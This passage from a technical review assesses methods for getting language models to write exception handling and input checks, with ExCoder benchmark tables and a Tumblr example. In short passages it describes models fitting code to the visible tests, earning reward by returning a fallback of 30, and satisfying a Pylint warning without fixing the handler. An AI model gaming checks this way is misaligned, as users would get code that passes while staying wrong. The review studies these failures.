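A more basic limitation is that every test case comes from a place where a developer had written a handler, so no method could earn a point by leaving the code alone. Tao and colleagues favour handling exceptions close to where they occur, whereas Zadka would leave the decision to the caller if only the caller knows what to do. Tao and colleagues say their call trace also runs upward to callers, but their published algorithm follows only the functions that the code calls, which can't show whether a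 caller already handles the failure. CatchAll could add handlers to an agent's project that already had too many and still score well. A fairer benchmark would include places where the right answer is no handler.

### Adding the missing checks

RobGen, the repair method from the CoderEval study, deals with missing input checks. The variant that makes the model more likely to generate `if` needs no retraining but requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which many commercial models don't expose in full.

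The method raised the smaller Qwen model's count of conditions from about the human level to more than two and a half times that, but this doesn't show that the functions needed the extra conditions. The method could easily turn code with too few checks into code with too many. To find out, someone would have to test each solution with bad inputs and count the checks that no input could trigger.

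### Specifying failures with tests

Tests can reduce the guesswork about which checks a function needs. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a Java method and one or more tests that expect the method to throw an exception. The model has to add the missing checks without breaking the method's normal behavior. This requires the most work from programmers, who must think of each failure and write a test for it, but it also lets them choose what counts as a failure.

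The tool ExCoder collects information before the model starts writing code. It lists the methods and variables that the new code can use and finds out how to construct the required exception. It also runs the tests and records which lines they reach and which exceptions already occur. It adds all of this to the prompt, along with the method and its ordinary tests.

To build a benchmark, Zhong and colleagues removed the developers' `throw` statements and the conditions around them from 304 methods in 75 projects. The baseline prompt contained only the method and the tests for exceptions. They first scored the answers on the developers' tests, then added tests that two automatic tools generated from the original code, an average of about 77 per method.

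| Model and prompt | Passed developers' tests | Also passed generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, baseline | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, ExCoder | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, baseline, four rounds of repair | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, ExCoder, four rounds of repair | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, baseline | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, ExCoder | 95.0% | 77.3% |

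ExCoder raised both models' scores by about 12 percentage points on each measure. Much of the gain probably came from more answers compiling, since the share that compiled rose from 85.2% to 95.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The list of available methods and variables helped more than any other single addition. These projects are old and public, so the models may have seen the original checks in training, but that would affect the baseline too.

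Repair means showing the model its compiler and test errors and letting it try again. With ExCoder, four rounds of repair added 10 points on the developers' tests but only 3 on the wider set. The model was partly fitting its code to the tests it was shown, just as a model in training could earn a reward by returning a fallback value of 30 when the only test expected 30.

### An empty string that passes

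Zhong and colleagues then had two experienced Java programmers and a coding agent compare Qwen2.5-Coder's passing answers with the original code. With ExCoder, 65 of 263 passing answers (24.7%) behaved differently from the original, as did 25.6% of the baseline's. ExCoder produced more passing answers, but they were about as likely to be right as the baseline's.

In 41 of the 65, the new check was too lenient, accepting some inputs that the original rejected without rejecting any new ones. In 8, it was too strict. The rest damaged existing code or threw the exception in the wrong circumstances.

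One lenient check came from a Java library for the blogging service Tumblr. A video post can contain either a video file or an embed code, which is a piece of HTML that points to a video elsewhere, but not both. The developer's method rejects a file if an embed code is already present:

```java
if (embed != null) {
    throw new IllegalArgumentException(...);
}
```

The test sets the embed code to `"something"`, then adds a file and expects the exception. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a condition that also requires the embed code not to be empty:

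```java
if (embed != null && !embed.isEmpty()) {
```

Zhong and colleagues point out that programmers commonly check for a missing string by testing whether it is null, empty, or blank (containing only spaces). The table shows what the method would do with each check when someone adds a file.

| Existing embed code | Null check (developer) | Null or empty check (model) | Null or blank check |
|---|---|---|---|
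| None (null) | accepts the file | accepts the file | accepts the file |
| `""` | throws | accepts the file | accepts the file |
| `"   "` | throws | throws | accepts the file |
| `"something"` | throws | throws | throws |

The test for `"something"` passes with all three checks, so the model couldn't tell from it which one the developer wanted. Treating an empty string as "no embed code" is a reasonable guess, but it's wrong here because the post would keep both the empty string and the file, and the library could send Tumblr a malformed post. A second test with `""` would have ruled out the model's version.

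The generated tests caught some of these differences, but they are derived from the original code, which a programmer adding new checks doesn't have. That programmer has to supply the boundary cases, such as an empty string, a negative number or a file that disappears while the program is using it.

### Gains at an equal budget

A method that calls a model several times should do better than a single answer simply because it has more chances. When Kadam re-tested published techniques for his review, he therefore compared them with best-of-n sampling, which means asking for several answers and keeping the best. A ranking program that relied heavily on static analysis chose the best answer.

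He tested 66 techniques on the model Gemma 4 31B. By point estimate, 51 of them improved their target over a single answer, but only one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% interval, and 22 fell below it. If none of the 66 had a real advantage, one or two would still beat best-of-n by that margin by chance.

In a smaller comparison with four models, asking for high-quality code in a single call raised the number of maintainability issues for every model. Dong's gain from the clean-code prompt on CoderEval therefore may not carry over to other models. Feedback from a static analysis tool and training on code quality beat best-of-n, but only on the issue counts that the tools produced. A language-model judge rated the code from the feedback loop lower for every model.

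It's easy to see how this could happen with exception handling. Suppose a loop reruns Pylint until the broad-catch warning in `load_timeout` disappears. The model could replace the silent fallback's `except Exception:` with this:

```python
    except (OSError, ValueError, KeyError, NameError):
        return 30
```

Pylint's broad-catch rule would now pass the handler, but a missing file, damaged JSON and the misspelled `setings` would all still return 30.

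Kadam measured correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security but not reliability, so his results don't directly test methods for error handling. The published ExCoder figures allow a rough check of whether extra attempts could replace the information ExCoder provides. For Qwen2.5-Coder they could not have, since it solved 73.4% of the tasks with the baseline prompt whether it had one attempt or ten. On the developers' tests, GPT-5 Mini solved 91.5% with ten baseline attempts and 95.0% with a single ExCoder attempt. On the wider set of tests, the ten attempts did slightly better, at 79.6% against 77.3%, but a programmer without those tests couldn't tell which of the ten to keep.

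CatchAll has not been compared with plain prompting given the same number of model calls. It calls the model at least three times for each handler, while Tao and colleagues gave plain prompting one attempt. If three plain attempts each had an independent 13% chance of passing, at least one would pass in 1 − 0.87³, or 34%, of cases, which is more than CatchAll's 29%. The real figure would be lower because repeated attempts by one model usually fail on the same cases, but nobody has measured how much lower.
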